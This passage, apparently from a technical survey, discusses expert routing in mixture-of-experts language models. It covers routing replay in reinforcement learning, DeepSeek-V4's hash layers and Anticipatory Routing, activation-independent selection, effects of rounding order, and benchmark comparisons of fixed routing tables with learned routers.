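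The router can therefore keep learning while its expert selections stay fixed. Unlike a hash layer, R3 stores a selection for each position in each response, so two occurrences of "bank" can go to different experts.

In one experiment with a single update per batch, training with GRPO alone collapsed at step 60. With R3, it lasted the full 180 steps, and the best average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 62.2 to 71.8. R3 slowed training by about 3% in these tests, but the slowdown depends on the software. *Relax* (2026) measured 32% in one training system and 1.9% in its own.

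Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, dispute part of this result in a later paper, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. They point out that replay changes what training optimises, because it improves the model for expert selections that the current router might not make. They found that R3 gave no benefit with one update per batch. They suggest their results may differ from those of Ma and colleagues because the earlier runs were shorter and used more precise arithmetic for generating responses.

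Replay became necessary when the team made several updates per batch. With two updates, the best method was to replay the expert selections that the training program had computed for the old model. With four or eight, R3 did better. The team suggests that R3's distortion of the goal outweighs its benefits when the model changes little between updates, but that the benefits are greater when it changes more.

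*PR2* (2026) raises the related objection that replay may keep training from reaching experts the router would otherwise have started to use. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) likewise argues that replay restricts the router's ability to adapt.

Developers can also make the algorithm less sensitive to routing changes instead of preventing them. In a 2025 paper, Zheng, Liu and colleagues replaced the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. They report that training then converged without replay. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, recommends whole-response ratios as the safer default for models with many experts, after a run with token ratios failed at step 10. It says token ratios can still work under cautious settings, though. Current systems do not always use replay.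 *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training system, includes R3 in several of its standard set-ups but leaves it off in its reference run for the model GLM-5.2.

### Anticipatory Routing in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek ran into instability earlier, in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek links the jumps in loss during this stage to outliers (extreme values) in the expert layers and to routing. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that going back to an earlier state of the model helped for a while, but the jumps returned.

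One of DeepSeek's two remedies, Anticipatory Routing, selects experts using an older version of the model. At training step $t$, the model computes its hidden states with the current parameters, $\theta_t$, but selects experts with $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$, the parameters from $\Delta t$ steps earlier. To avoid loading both sets of parameters at once, the training program fetches the data for step $t$ at step $t-\Delta t$, runs it through the network, and stores the selections for use at step $t$.

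These selections still depend on context, because the older network computes its own hidden states from the same text. But the most recent updates can't affect them. The method may help because an extreme activation produced by one of those updates can't immediately change which experts train on the token. The method should make no difference in the three hash layers.

The extra pass through the network adds about 20% to training time while the method is active, so DeepSeek uses it only when the program detects a jump in the loss. The program then goes back to a slightly earlier point in training, uses Anticipatory Routing for a period and returns to ordinary routing. DeepSeek reports that the added training time was negligible overall and that the model performed no worse.

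The evidence for the method is thin, however. DeepSeek does not report how often the loss jumped with and without it. The other remedy, which limits the size of certain values inside the experts, was used throughout the training of both models, so it is hard to tell how much each remedy contributed. DeepSeek acknowledges that it has no full theory of why either works.

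## What it means for routing to be insensitive to activations

If the hidden state changes while the text stays the same, a hash layer's choice of experts stays the same, but a learned router's may change. Defining this difference exactly takes care because the model computes the hidden state from the text.

### Defining activation-independent selection

Let $x$ be the token IDs of a text, $h$ the hidden states inside the model, and $S(x, h)$ the selection for one token at one layer. The selection is activation-independent if

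$$S(x, h) = S(x, h') \quad \text{for every } x,\ h \text{ and } h'$$

In words, once the token IDs are given, no change to any hidden state changes the selection.

A hash layer meets this definition. Roller and colleagues write the layer as $\text{FFN}_{\text{hash}(x_t)}(h_t)$, where the subscript selects the expert. The subscript does not contain $h_t$, so replacing $h_t$ with another vector cannot change which expert is selected.

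The definition lets $h$ vary while $x$ stays fixed, which does not happen when a model just runs on a text. With the parameters and arithmetic fixed, the text determines the hidden states and therefore also what a learned router selects. Hash layers and learned routers behave differently only when something changes the hidden states but not the token IDs, such as a researcher editing the activations, further training changing the parameters, or another program rounding the numbers differently.

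Selection can depend on context without depending on activations. This happens in the bigram hash because the previous token's ID is also part of $x$. DeepSeek's tables use only the current token's ID, so their selections depend on neither context nor activations.

Routing is insensitive to activations if no change to the hidden state, whatever its size or direction, can change which experts the router selects. A test based on derivatives would count a learned router as insensitive at nearly every hidden state, because the gradient of top-k selection is zero almost everywhere. Testing only some directions could also miss a learned router's sensitivity. A learned router in DeepSeek-V4-Flash compares a vector of 4,096 numbers with 256 rows, so the vector can move in at least 3,840 independent directions without changing any raw score, but a change in one of the remaining directions can still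 switch experts.

Activation independence concerns only the selection. The experts' outputs still depend on the hidden state, and so do the gate weights in DeepSeek-V4.

### An example with three experts

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and a layer sends each token to one of three experts. The router's rows are $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (-1, -1)$. A token arrives with $h = (1.0, 0.9)$, and then something adds $(0, 0.2)$ to it. A second version of the layer selects experts with a lookup table, which assigns this token to expert 1. In both versions, the gate weight is the selected expert's softmax score over all three experts.

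| | $h = (1.0, 0.9)$ | $h = (1.0, 1.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.0, 0.9, −1.9 | 1.0, 1.1, −2.1 |
| Softmax scores | 0.51, 0.46, 0.03 | 0.47, 0.51, 0.02 |
| Learned router | Expert 1, weight 0.51 | Expert 2, weight 0.51 |
| Lookup table | Expert 1, weight 0.51 | Expert 1, weight 0.47 |

The learned router switches to expert 2. The table still selects expert 1, but the layer gives that expert's output slightly less weight, and the output itself changes because expert 1 receives a different vector.

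A smaller change, such as adding $(0, 0.05)$, would leave the learned router on expert 1 as well. The boundary between experts 1 and 2 is the line where the two numbers in $h$ are equal, about 0.07 from $(1.0, 0.9)$. The two experts have the same gate weight, $g$, on that line, but the layer's output jumps from $g\,E_1(h)$ to $g\,E_2(h)$ when $h$ crosses it. With the table, the output changes gradually however far $h$ moves.

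Under DeepSeek's rule, gate weights depend only on the scores of the experts in the token's row, so the weight can move the other way. If the row lists experts 1 and 3, the same change raises expert 1's weight from about 0.75 to 0.77, because expert 3's score falls and expert 2's score doesn't count.

### Training and activation dependence

The contrast between fixed and learned routing combines two questions. One is whether training adjusts the parameters that determine the selection. The other is whether the selection depends on the hidden state. The answers can combine in four ways:

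| | Selection ignores the hidden state | Selection depends on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| **Training does not adjust the router** | Hash table | Frozen random router |
| **Training adjusts the router** | Token Switch | Standard learned router |

A frozen random router multiplies the hidden state by a scoring matrix of random numbers that training never updates, so its selection still depends on activations. In the example above, adding $(0, 0.2)$ would have switched the expert whether the three rows came from training or from a random number generator. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) tested a frozen random router against a standard learned one in *Self-Routing*.

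Token Switch, which Roller and colleagues compared with their hash layers, learns to choose an expert from the token's identity instead of the hidden state. StableMoE trains a small second router to do the same, then freezes it. After training, such a router amounts to a lookup table, so the finished model works the same way as one whose table was fixed before training.

DeepSeek's hash layers belong in the same category as the hash table even though they contain a trained gate, because the gate affects only how the selected experts' outputs are weighted. Whether the router was trained matters for how the experts came to divide up the tokens. The effect of editing a finished model's activations depends instead on whether expert selection uses the hidden state.

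Sometimes the selection depends on hidden states in a separate network. With the predicted-token hash, editing the main model's hidden states doesn't change the selection, but editing the hidden states of the separate transformer that predicts the token can. The same is true of Anticipatory Routing, where the separate network is an older version of the model. Anyone who claims that routing is activation-independent therefore has to specify which network's activations they mean.

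### Self-Routing

The design that gives *Self-Routing* its title has no router parameters at all, but its selection depends on the hidden state. In a layer with $N$ experts, the last $N$ numbers of the hidden state serve directly as the raw scores:

$$z = h_{[H-N:H]}$$

where $H$ is the length of the hidden state. Top-k selection and weighting then proceed as usual. Mohamud and colleagues used $H = 768$ and $N = 8$, with two experts per token. If the last eight numbers are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and five negative values, the layer selects experts 1 and 2. Adding 0.4 to the third makes it select experts 3 and 1.

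Self-Routing is hard to place in the table's rows. It is mathematically the same as a frozen scoring matrix with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere, so training adjusts nothing in the router. But the routing is still learned, because training adjusts the rest of the model, and the earlier layers can learn to write useful expert scores into the eight positions the matrix reads. The column is easy to determine, since changing one of those eight numbers can change which experts are selected.

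Mohamud and colleagues compared five versions of a 12-layer language model about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained all five on the same web text, without any load-balancing penalty. Besides the learned, frozen random and Self-Routing versions, they included one that drew fresh random scores every time it ran and one without experts. These are the perplexities on two standard test sets:

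| Routing | LAMBADA | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 19.3 | 26.7 |
| Frozen random router | 20.1 | 27.0 |
| Self-Routing | 18.9 | 27.4 |
| Fresh random scores | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| No experts | 31.6 | 33.6 |

The three versions that use the hidden state have similar results, which suggests that the rest of a small model can adapt to almost any fixed way of computing expert scores from that state. The learned router's matrices account for only about 70,000 of its model's 521 million parameters, so removing them saves very little.

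Routing with fresh random scores did worse than having no experts. Mohamud and colleagues conclude that routing needs to depend on the content of the text. Their experiment doesn't show that it needs to depend on the hidden state, however, because they did not test a table indexed by token ID. In Roller and colleagues' Reddit experiments, a fixed random table of this kind reached a perplexity of 23.22, compared with 24.90 without experts. One difference is that a fixed table always gives an expert the same token IDs, while fresh random scores give every expert a mix of all of them.

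The version with fresh random scores also shows that routing can be independent of activations without being predictable. If the random draws are held constant, changing a hidden state does not change the selection, so the routing meets the definition. But the token IDs do not determine the selection either, so nobody can predict it before the model runs. A hash layer's selection is both independent of activations and predictable from the text.

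Expert selections alone cannot show that routing is independent of activations. In the first two layers of the learned, frozen random and Self-Routing versions, nearly all tokens went to the same two experts. Someone who saw only those selections might conclude that the hidden state didn't affect them, although all three routing rules use it. Deeper in the network, Self-Routing spread tokens more evenly than the learned router. The busiest expert in each layer received 37.7% of tokens on average with Self-Routing and 45.3% with the learned router. This comparison favors Self-Routing, though, because designers normally train learned routers with some form of load balancing.

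### Text that the model writes itself

Generation complicates the definition because the model's activations determine the next token, and that token's ID determines its expert selection in the hash layers. Suppose a model is continuing "She sat on the", and "bank" is slightly more probable than "bench". A researcher edits a hidden state at the last position, making "bench" more probable than "bank". The model writes "bench", and when it processes that token as the next input, its hash layers look up the row for "bench" instead of the row for "bank". The edit has therefore changed a later selection.

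This is consistent with the definition, which holds the token IDs fixed. The edit changed the text, which changed the selection. If the edited model were run on the original sentence, with "bank" in place, the hash layers would select the same experts as before the edit, while a learned router could select different ones.

The effect on DeepSeek's hash layers also ends as soon as the texts match again. If both versions continue with "and waited", those two words use the same table rows in both, because the lookup depends only on the current token. A bigram hash could still choose a different expert for "and", because the word before it differs, but not for "waited". Learned routers could choose different experts for all the remaining words, because attention carries forward information from "bank" or "bench".

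Researchers who compare routes before and after an edit therefore need to keep the text fixed or compare only the positions before the first token that differs. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in a hash layer's expert selection for evidence that the layer responds to activations.

### Inputs without a token ID

Software for running language models often lets users supply embeddings instead of token IDs. Researchers do this to test vectors that match no token, such as a point halfway between "bank" and "shore". A learned router can choose experts for any such vector, but a table that lists experts by token ID has no row for it.

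DeepSeek-V4's hash layers look up the token ID in the routing table, so they can't route from embeddings alone, even though the *DeepSeek-V4* page in the Transformers documentation lists token IDs and embeddings as alternative inputs, either of which can be left out. The notes that accompany the code, Transformers' *Add DeepSeek V4*, describe separate router classes for table lookup and for scores, and a layer that takes both the token IDs and the hidden state as inputs.

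vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, requires IDs even when the user supplies embeddings. Its code for DeepSeek-V4 starts from the supplied vectors, but it still passes the IDs separately to every layer. The two can therefore disagree. A user could supply the embedding of "bank" with the ID of "tree", and a hash layer that looked up the ID would use the row for "tree" while its experts processed the vector for "bank". If a researcher moved the embedding gradually from "bank" to "shore" and kept the same ID, the selection in the hash layers would not change at any point along the way.

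NVIDIA's code similarly passes token IDs to the hash gate separately from the hidden state. The hash gate has the same interface as the ordinary gate, which receives only the hidden state, so the surrounding code has to store the IDs on the gate just before each call. Editing the hidden state doesn't change the stored ID, so the gate still looks up the same row.

NVIDIA also documents a version of the model with optional image inputs, which raise the same problem because a piece of an image has no text token ID to look up. If a layer used a table to route text but scored the hidden states of image pieces, its routing would be activation-independent only for text. Any statement about DeepSeek's hash layers therefore has to be limited to inputs that have a token ID.

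### Rounding differences

The same text and parameters can produce different hidden states, because the rounded result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

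DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses six routed experts per token, so their outputs can be added in $6! = 720$ different orders. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested the effect of changing only this order. The experiments ran in a program called Colibri on one computer's CPU. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause differences.

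In the first experiment, Zhu froze the model's state at the sixth layer while it was continuing "why the sheep". The selected experts, their gate weights and their outputs stayed the same. Zhu then added the outputs in each of the 720 orders, rounding the running total to BF16 after every step, and let the model continue normally. Every order produced a different hidden state, but the model wrote only ten different eight-token continuations. When Zhu also rounded each expert's output to BF16 before adding, swapping the first two terms made no difference, so only 360 orders were distinct. These led to 11 continuations.

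The continuations can differ in meaning. For a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend called yesterday", 202 of the 360 orders led to text about layoffs at the friend's company, 113 to text about hiring, and 45 to neither. Zhu reran ten of the orders twice each and got identical text both times, so the result depended on the arithmetic.

To see how common such splits are, Zhu tried 50 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. The continuations had split for 12 prompts after eight tokens, 24 after 16 and 36 after 32. Ten of the prompts were written to be sensitive to small changes, but they accounted for only three of the first 12 splits. For each prompt, Zhu used the order that most disturbed the sixth layer's hidden state, so an arbitrary order would probably cause fewer splits.

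None of these single-layer tests recorded the later selections. A second experiment did, and it varied the order in every layer. Zhu ran three prompts with 64 random sets of orders each, 192 runs in total, and repeated them at four combinations of precision. FP32, the more precise format, has 32 bits. The table shows in how many runs the eight generated tokens changed, compared first with the unmodified program and then with the same precision in a standard order.

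| Experts' outputs | Running total | Changed from unmodified program | Changed from standard order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | 161 | 115 |
| BF16 | FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| FP32 | BF16 | 178 | 123 |
| BF16 | BF16 | 172 | 114 |

The selections never changed for the combination in the second row. For the other three, at least one selection differed from each reference in all 192 runs. The second column of results better isolates the effect of order, because the first also includes the effect of changing the precision.

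The most precise combination, in the first row, was less stable than the one in the second. This is probably because BF16 numbers are short enough for FP32 to add six of them with little or no rounding, so the order hardly matters. Full FP32 outputs use all the available digits, so adding them requires some rounding. The second row matches the program's normal arithmetic, so in these tests the unmodified program would have given the same results in any order. The divergence came from arithmetic that Zhu had altered.

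In 65 runs of the three unstable combinations, the selections differed from those of the unmodified program but the tokens did not. Hash layers select experts by token ID, so the three hash layers must have made the same selections in those runs, and every difference must be in the 40 layers with learned routers.

Zhu traced one of the altered runs on "why the sheep". By the end of the third layer, the last hash layer, the hidden state for the prompt's last word differed slightly from its normal value. The fourth layer has the model's first learned router, whose sixth-ranked expert normally led the seventh by only 0.0034. The altered arithmetic shifted some scores by as much as 0.0145, and expert 143 replaced expert 225. The first four generated tokens, "are not in the", stayed the same, but the model then wrote "pen" instead of "fold". Both versions continued with ". The sheep", so the hash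 layers could have selected different experts only for "pen" and "fold".

A difference between two runs can persist even when they choose the same token, because attention stores information from earlier positions and reuses it later. In one branch of the single-layer experiment, the altered and normal runs chose the same next token, but 131,444 of the 5.9 million stored numbers already differed. When Zhu added those differences to a normal run, that run matched the altered one in every recorded hidden state and expert selection over the next seven tokens. Therefore, even with the same parameters, identical token IDs do not guarantee identical hidden states, although they do guarantee identical expert selections in a hash layer.

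The study does not show that changes in expert selection caused the changes in text. Zhu did not rerun the altered arithmetic with the original experts held fixed, and rounding also changes the outputs of experts that stay selected. A rounding difference could therefore also change the text generated by a model made only of hash layers, and the new token IDs would then change its later selections.

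The experiments also don't measure how often this happens in normal use, since they covered one model in one program and used deliberately chosen orders. Ma and colleagues' comparison is a better guide to frequency because it used two programs that developers actually run, although it tested a Qwen model instead of DeepSeek's.

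## Whether learning the routes improves the model

Whether a learned router predicts text better than a fixed table depends largely on the learned router tested. In 2021, fixed tables matched or beat learned routers in most comparisons. Stronger learned routers beat the tables in 2022, and a learned router did so again in a vendor's test in 2025.

### Tables against Switch in 2021

Comparisons from before 2025 are history by now, because they used small models and routers without later improvements such as DeepSeek's load-balancing bias. They still include the most detailed tests of tables indexed by token ID. Roller and colleagues trained pairs of models on Reddit discussions that differed only in using a balanced table or the learned router from the Switch Transformer. These are the perplexities on validation text, which the models had not trained on:

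| Experts | Table | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in one layer | 24.01 | 24.00 |
| 32 in one layer | 23.58 | 23.79 |
| 64 in one layer | 23.16 | 23.65 |
| 128 in one layer | 22.89 | 23.52 |
| 16 in each of five layers | 23.21 | 23.00 |

The same model without experts had a perplexity of 24.90. With experts in a single layer, the fixed routing table matched Switch's learned routing at 16 experts, and its perplexity was 0.63 lower at 128. Switch had the lower perplexity when five layers had experts.

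Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) treated a difference in loss of less than 0.02 as insignificant, after finding that repeat runs of their own models differed by up to 0.01. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so at a perplexity of 23 that threshold is nearly 0.5 points of perplexity. By that standard, the table's lead with 64 experts is barely significant, its lead with 128 is clearer, and Switch's lead with five layers could be noise. The threshold comes from different models, so it is only a rough guide.

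The strength of the load-balancing penalty made a larger difference to Switch's perplexity than the choice between Switch and a routing table. With 64 experts and no penalty, Switch reached a perplexity of 24.80, barely better than having no experts. The best of the five penalty settings gave the 23.65 in the table above. In the five-layer model, a weaker penalty raised Switch's perplexity from 23.00 to 23.19, which removed nearly all of its lead.

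Hashing also had lower perplexity than Switch on a second dataset, a mixture of web text and other sources with a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens. With 64 experts in one layer, perplexity was 26.99 for hashing and 27.41 for Switch, compared with 28.85 without experts. When Roller and colleagues trained the Reddit models further on a set of dialogue tasks, perplexity was 13.45 for hashing and 13.67 for Switch, or 13.61 if they froze Switch's router during the extra training.

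On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the result depended on the vocabulary. Both models had 16 experts in one layer. With the 8,008-token vocabulary from the Reddit experiments, the table reached a perplexity of 11.58 and Switch 11.67. With the dataset's standard vocabulary of 267,739 tokens, Switch did better, with 31.76 to the table's 32.32. (Perplexities with different vocabularies are not comparable.) Roller and colleagues concluded that a table built on a smaller vocabulary is easier to learn from. A larger vocabulary contains more rare tokens, and a table assigns each of them to an expert without regard to how they are used. A learned router can send a rare token to the same expert as a common one if their hidden states are similar, which may explain why Switch did better with the larger vocabulary.

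### What the different tables show

Roller and colleagues also changed what the lookup reads while keeping 64 experts in one layer. Each of these variants on the Reddit data tests a different idea about what makes routing useful:

| What chooses the expert | Perplexity | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no experts) | 24.90 | Baseline |
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 | Whether a fixed table helps at all |
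| Current token, random table | 23.22 | Whether even loads improve prediction |
| Current token, similar tokens together | 23.90 | Whether similar tokens should share an expert |
| Current token, similar tokens apart | 23.17 | Whether similar tokens should be separated |
| Previous token | 24.16 | How much the current token matters |
| Previous and current tokens | 24.19 | Whether adding nearby context helps |
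| Position in the text | 25.07 | Whether extra experts help by themselves |
| Predicted next token | 25.02 | Whether a guess at the answer helps |
| Actual next token | 1.97 | How much a selection can reveal |

The position result shows that extra parameters are not enough. The experts improved prediction only when the selection carried some information about the words.

Assigning similar tokens to the same expert raised perplexity by 0.68 compared with a random table, while spreading them across experts did not raise it. Roller and colleagues suggest that grouping similar tokens may also explain Switch's weakness. A learned router computes a simple function of the hidden state, so it tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, much as the clustered table does.

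Adding the previous token to the lookup also made predictions worse, even though it gave the router more context. This may be because the added information is less relevant and because there are more items to assign, which would fit the result with the large Wikitext vocabulary. The experiment therefore shows that a random table over pairs of tokens is a poor way to use context, not that context is useless for routing.

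The last row is the oracle hash, and converting perplexity to bits shows how much its choice of expert reveals about the next token. A perplexity of 24.90 means about 4.6 bits of uncertainty per token ($\log_2 24.90$), and 1.97 means about 1 bit. The choice of expert therefore supplied about 3.7 bits, well under the 6-bit maximum for 64 experts. The network can use this information without receiving the expert's number as an input, because each expert learns to predict only its own group of next tokens.

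A router can therefore score well by leaking the answer, and any comparison of routers has to rule this out. Routing on the predicted next token doesn't leak the answer, because the prediction is made from earlier text that the model already has.

Using different tables across layers also lowered perplexity. A single layer of 16 experts gave a perplexity of 24.01. Five such layers that shared one table gave 23.74, and five with different tables gave 23.21, so about two-thirds of the gain came from grouping the tokens differently in each layer. MultiHash, which assembles each expert from separately hashed pieces, similarly benefited from using several hashes. With 32 experts in one layer, its perplexity fell from 23.58 with one hash to 23.28 with eight. The MultiHash model had 483 million parameters, yet its perplexity was lower than the 23.52 of a Switch model with 128 experts and 1.28 billion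 parameters.

### Token Switch

A hash layer differs from Switch both in what it reads and in whether training adjusts it. Token Switch, the router from Roller and colleagues that learns to choose an expert from the token's identity, helps separate the two:

| Router | Reads | Learned | 64 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Hidden state | Yes | 23.65 | 23.52 |
| Token Switch | Token identity | Yes | 23.43 | 23.26 |
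| Balanced table | Token identity | No | 23.16 | 22.89 |

With 64 experts, routing by the token's identity instead of the hidden state improved perplexity by 0.22, and fixing the assignment of tokens to experts instead of learning it improved perplexity by another 0.27. The pattern was the same with 128 experts. If these differences are real, the token's identity was a better basis for routing than the hidden state, and fixed groups of tokens worked better than learned ones.

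But each step is smaller than Clark and colleagues' threshold. The second step also changes more than whether the routes are learned, because Switch multiplies the expert's output by a gate weight and trains with a balancing penalty, while the hash layer does neither. Roller and colleagues suggest that the first step may arise because the hidden state leans towards the model's prediction of the next token. Their test with predicted tokens had shown that predictions are a poor basis for routing.

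### A larger test against BASE

Roller and colleagues ran their largest comparison against BASE Layer, which balances the load by assigning the tokens in a batch to experts jointly. Both models had 4.5 billion parameters and 25 layers, with the experts in the middle of the network. Apart from the routing, both used the BASE design and training settings.

The hash model had lower perplexity at every step of the 40,000-step run. It led early because its experts could specialise from the start, while BASE was still learning which tokens to send to each expert. Later, BASE became slightly unstable, which Roller and colleagues attribute to tokens moving between experts. The hash model also completed about 11% more training updates per second because it skipped a round of communication between processors. Spreading the same number of parameters over three hash layers improved predictions slightly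 further.

BASE balances its experts by design, so poor balancing does not explain why hashing beat it in this run. But this is a single training run that stopped after 40,000 steps, so it does not show whether BASE would have caught up with more training.

### Stronger learned routers in 2022

Clark and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, tested routing on a much larger scale. They trained 168 models, each on 130 billion tokens of English text, with up to 1.3 billion parameters before adding experts. Every other feed-forward layer had between 2 and 512 experts, and each token used one expert in each of these layers.

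They compared a fixed routing table with two learned routers. The first, Sinkhorn-BASE, is a variant of BASE that uses a faster method to even out the assignments. The second uses reinforcement learning, so it becomes more likely to repeat a choice of expert if the model then gave the correct next token a higher probability than expected. The table assigns each token to the expert whose number is the remainder when the token ID is divided by the number of experts. Token IDs in their vocabulary roughly follow frequency, so this spreads the most common tokens over different experts.

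Sinkhorn-BASE had the lowest loss at every model size, followed by reinforcement learning and then the table. All three improved on models without experts. To describe how the loss $L$ depends on scale, Clark and colleagues fitted a formula for each router:

$$\log L = a \log N + b \log \hat{E} + c \log N \log \hat{E} + d$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model before adding experts and $\hat{E}$ is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off at both extremes. The combined coefficient on $\log \hat{E}$ is $b + c \log N$. It is negative while adding experts reduces the loss. Because $c$ is positive, the benefit shrinks as the model grows and disappears when $\log N = -b/c$.

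The formula puts that point at 937 billion parameters for Sinkhorn-BASE but only 83 billion for the table. The reinforcement-learning router's figure is 85 billion, little better than the table's, so a learned router does not necessarily scale well. These estimates are extrapolated far beyond the largest model tested, and they apply only to training on 130 billion tokens. Clark and colleagues expect the limits to rise with more training text.

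Each expert could process only a limited number of tokens at a time, and the table spread tokens less evenly as the number of experts grew. This may have affected the ranking, since some of the table's deficit could come from tokens that exceeded an expert's limit rather than from ignoring context.

Sinkhorn-BASE can also leak information about later tokens, because it assigns many tokens at once and a token's expert can depend on what comes later in the same text. Clark and colleagues found that larger models were unstable unless tokens from different texts were shuffled together before assignment. They suspect that the models had been using information about later tokens, as in the oracle test, but did not confirm it. This leakage cannot explain the whole ranking, because the reinforcement-learning router does not reassign tokens jointly and still beat the table.

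### Frozen routers

A frozen router leaves its scoring rule untrained but still reads the hidden state, so it tests the value of training the router separately from the value of using context. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, compared frozen and learned routers in models based on the smallest version of GPT-2. Every layer had four experts and used two per token. They trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages, and on Wikipedia articles in four languages:

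| Routing | OpenWebText | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 22.63 | 9.91 |
| Frozen at its random starting values | 22.69 | 9.81 |
| Drawn again at every training step | 26.88 | 11.75 |
| No experts, same active parameters | 24.39 | 10.83 |
| No experts, same total parameters | 22.70 | 10.07 |

Freezing the router made almost no difference, but redrawing its parameters at every step removed the benefit of having experts. Fan and colleagues ran each version only once, but the gap between frozen and redrawn routers is far too large to be due to chance.

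They stress that a frozen router differs from a hash layer because the rest of the model can adapt its hidden states to the router. Their result is therefore evidence that the router doesn't need training, but it doesn't settle whether the router should read the hidden state.

Mohamud and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with eight experts per layer. Their frozen and learned routers gave similar perplexities, and the frozen router scored slightly higher on three multiple-choice tests of language understanding and everyday reasoning (38.9% to 38.5%, 65.9% to 65.6% and 54.1% to 53.8%). Those differences are too small to show that either router is better.

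Dikkala and colleagues defended learned routing in *On the Benefits of Learning to Route in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2023). According to Mohamud and colleagues, the paper provides theoretical and experimental evidence that a trainable router can learn structured divisions of the input, and that this gives it a meaningful advantage over routing that ignores the data. Fan and colleagues cite the same paper as agreeing with their own result. Both readings can be right if most of the advantage comes from responding to the input, which a frozen router also does.

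Fan and colleagues also tested an intuitive fixed rule on the Wikipedia data, sending each text to an expert reserved for its language. Perplexity was 11.72, compared with 11.61 for learned routing that was also done once per text. Both were only slightly better than the basic model without experts, at 11.82, so an intuitive way of dividing texts among experts is not necessarily useful.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

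An untrained router did noticeably worse than a trained one in models with many small experts. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikitext-103, with 1,024 experts per layer and a single internal neuron in each expert. It mainly tested routers that compare a compressed version of the hidden state with a learned vector for each expert.

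| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Standard learned router | 32.76 |
| Best learned comparison router | 33.93 |
| No experts, same computation | 34.49 |
| Frozen random expert vectors | 35.03 |
| Hash on position | 36.04 |

In Ternovtsii and Bilak's experiments, fixed routing did 2.3 to 3.3 worse than the standard learned router. They call the loss graceful because fixed routing was only 1.1 to 2.1 worse than their best comparison router. Both fixed versions also did worse than an ordinary model using the same computation, so their experts brought no benefit. The hash result is weak evidence about token-ID tables, because this hash used the token's position. Roller and colleagues' position hash had also failed to improve on a model without experts.

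The frozen result is harder to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' finding. One difference is that they had only four experts per layer and used half of them for each token, so a poor selection did less harm. Ternovtsii and Bilak also ran each fixed version only once. But repeat runs of any one comparison router differed by at most 0.44, while the frozen router did 2.3 worse than the standard learned one.

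A small experiment suggests that learning the routes can speed up training without changing the final accuracy. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) tests networks on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division. With four experts and a learned router, all five runs reached 99% accuracy, typically after about 10,000 passes through the training data. With a frozen random router, four of the five reached it, with a median of about 27,500 passes, and the fifth was still at chance accuracy after 40,000. A task with one exact rule is very different from predicting text, so the experiment shows only that such a difference is possible.

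The most recent direct comparison of token-ID tables with learned routing is *Router Wars* (2025), a blog post by the AI chip maker Cerebras. Its hash rule, like Clark and colleagues', chooses an expert by the remainder when the token ID is divided by the number of experts. Its learned router is a trained scoring matrix with a load-balancing penalty. Cerebras compared both with ordinary models trained with the same computation, at the size an earlier scaling study had found most efficient.

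With 16 experts, hashing reduced the loss by 1.5% and the learned router reduced it by 4%. If the ordinary model had a loss of 3, or a perplexity of about 20.1, these reductions would lower its perplexity to about 19.2 and 17.8. Increasing the number of experts to 128 barely increased hashing's gain, and the learned router's gain was then three times as large as hashing's. The text of the post does not give the model sizes, training data or number of runs, so the result is hard to check.

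Cerebras explains the gap by noting that hashing ignores context. The word "function" needs different processing in a computer program and in a mathematics paper, but hashing sends both uses to the same expert, so they have to share its parameters.

The post also says that hashing gave every expert the same number of tokens. This may be nearly true with 16 experts, but it cannot be true in general, because Clark and colleagues found that the same rule distributes tokens less evenly as experts are added.

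### Why the results conflict

Differences in the quality of the learned router probably explain most of the disagreement. Converting Roller and colleagues' perplexities to losses makes them roughly comparable with Cerebras' figures. With 16 experts in each of five layers, Roller and colleagues' hash table reduced the loss by 2.2% compared with the model without experts, and Switch, which learns its routes, reduced it by 2.5%. Cerebras reports reductions of 1.5% for hashing and 4% for learned routing. The gain from hashing is similar in both, but the gain from learned routing is much larger in the later test. The two sets of experiments used different data and baselines, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation.

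Clark and colleagues found that Switch was very sensitive to the strength of its balancing penalty, whereas Sinkhorn-BASE stayed reliable as they varied the size of the model and the number of experts. Roller and colleagues took their own results as a sign that perhaps none of the learned routers of 2021 worked particularly well.

A weak learned router would also explain why the two sets of tests show opposite trends as experts are added. Roller and colleagues proposed that learning matters less when there are many experts, because many different assignments then work well. But in their tests Switch gained only 0.13 when the number of experts doubled from 64 to 128, which suggests that it was failing to use them. The learned router in Cerebras' tests kept improving up to 128 experts. Each added expert also makes it harder for a table to divide the common tokens evenly.

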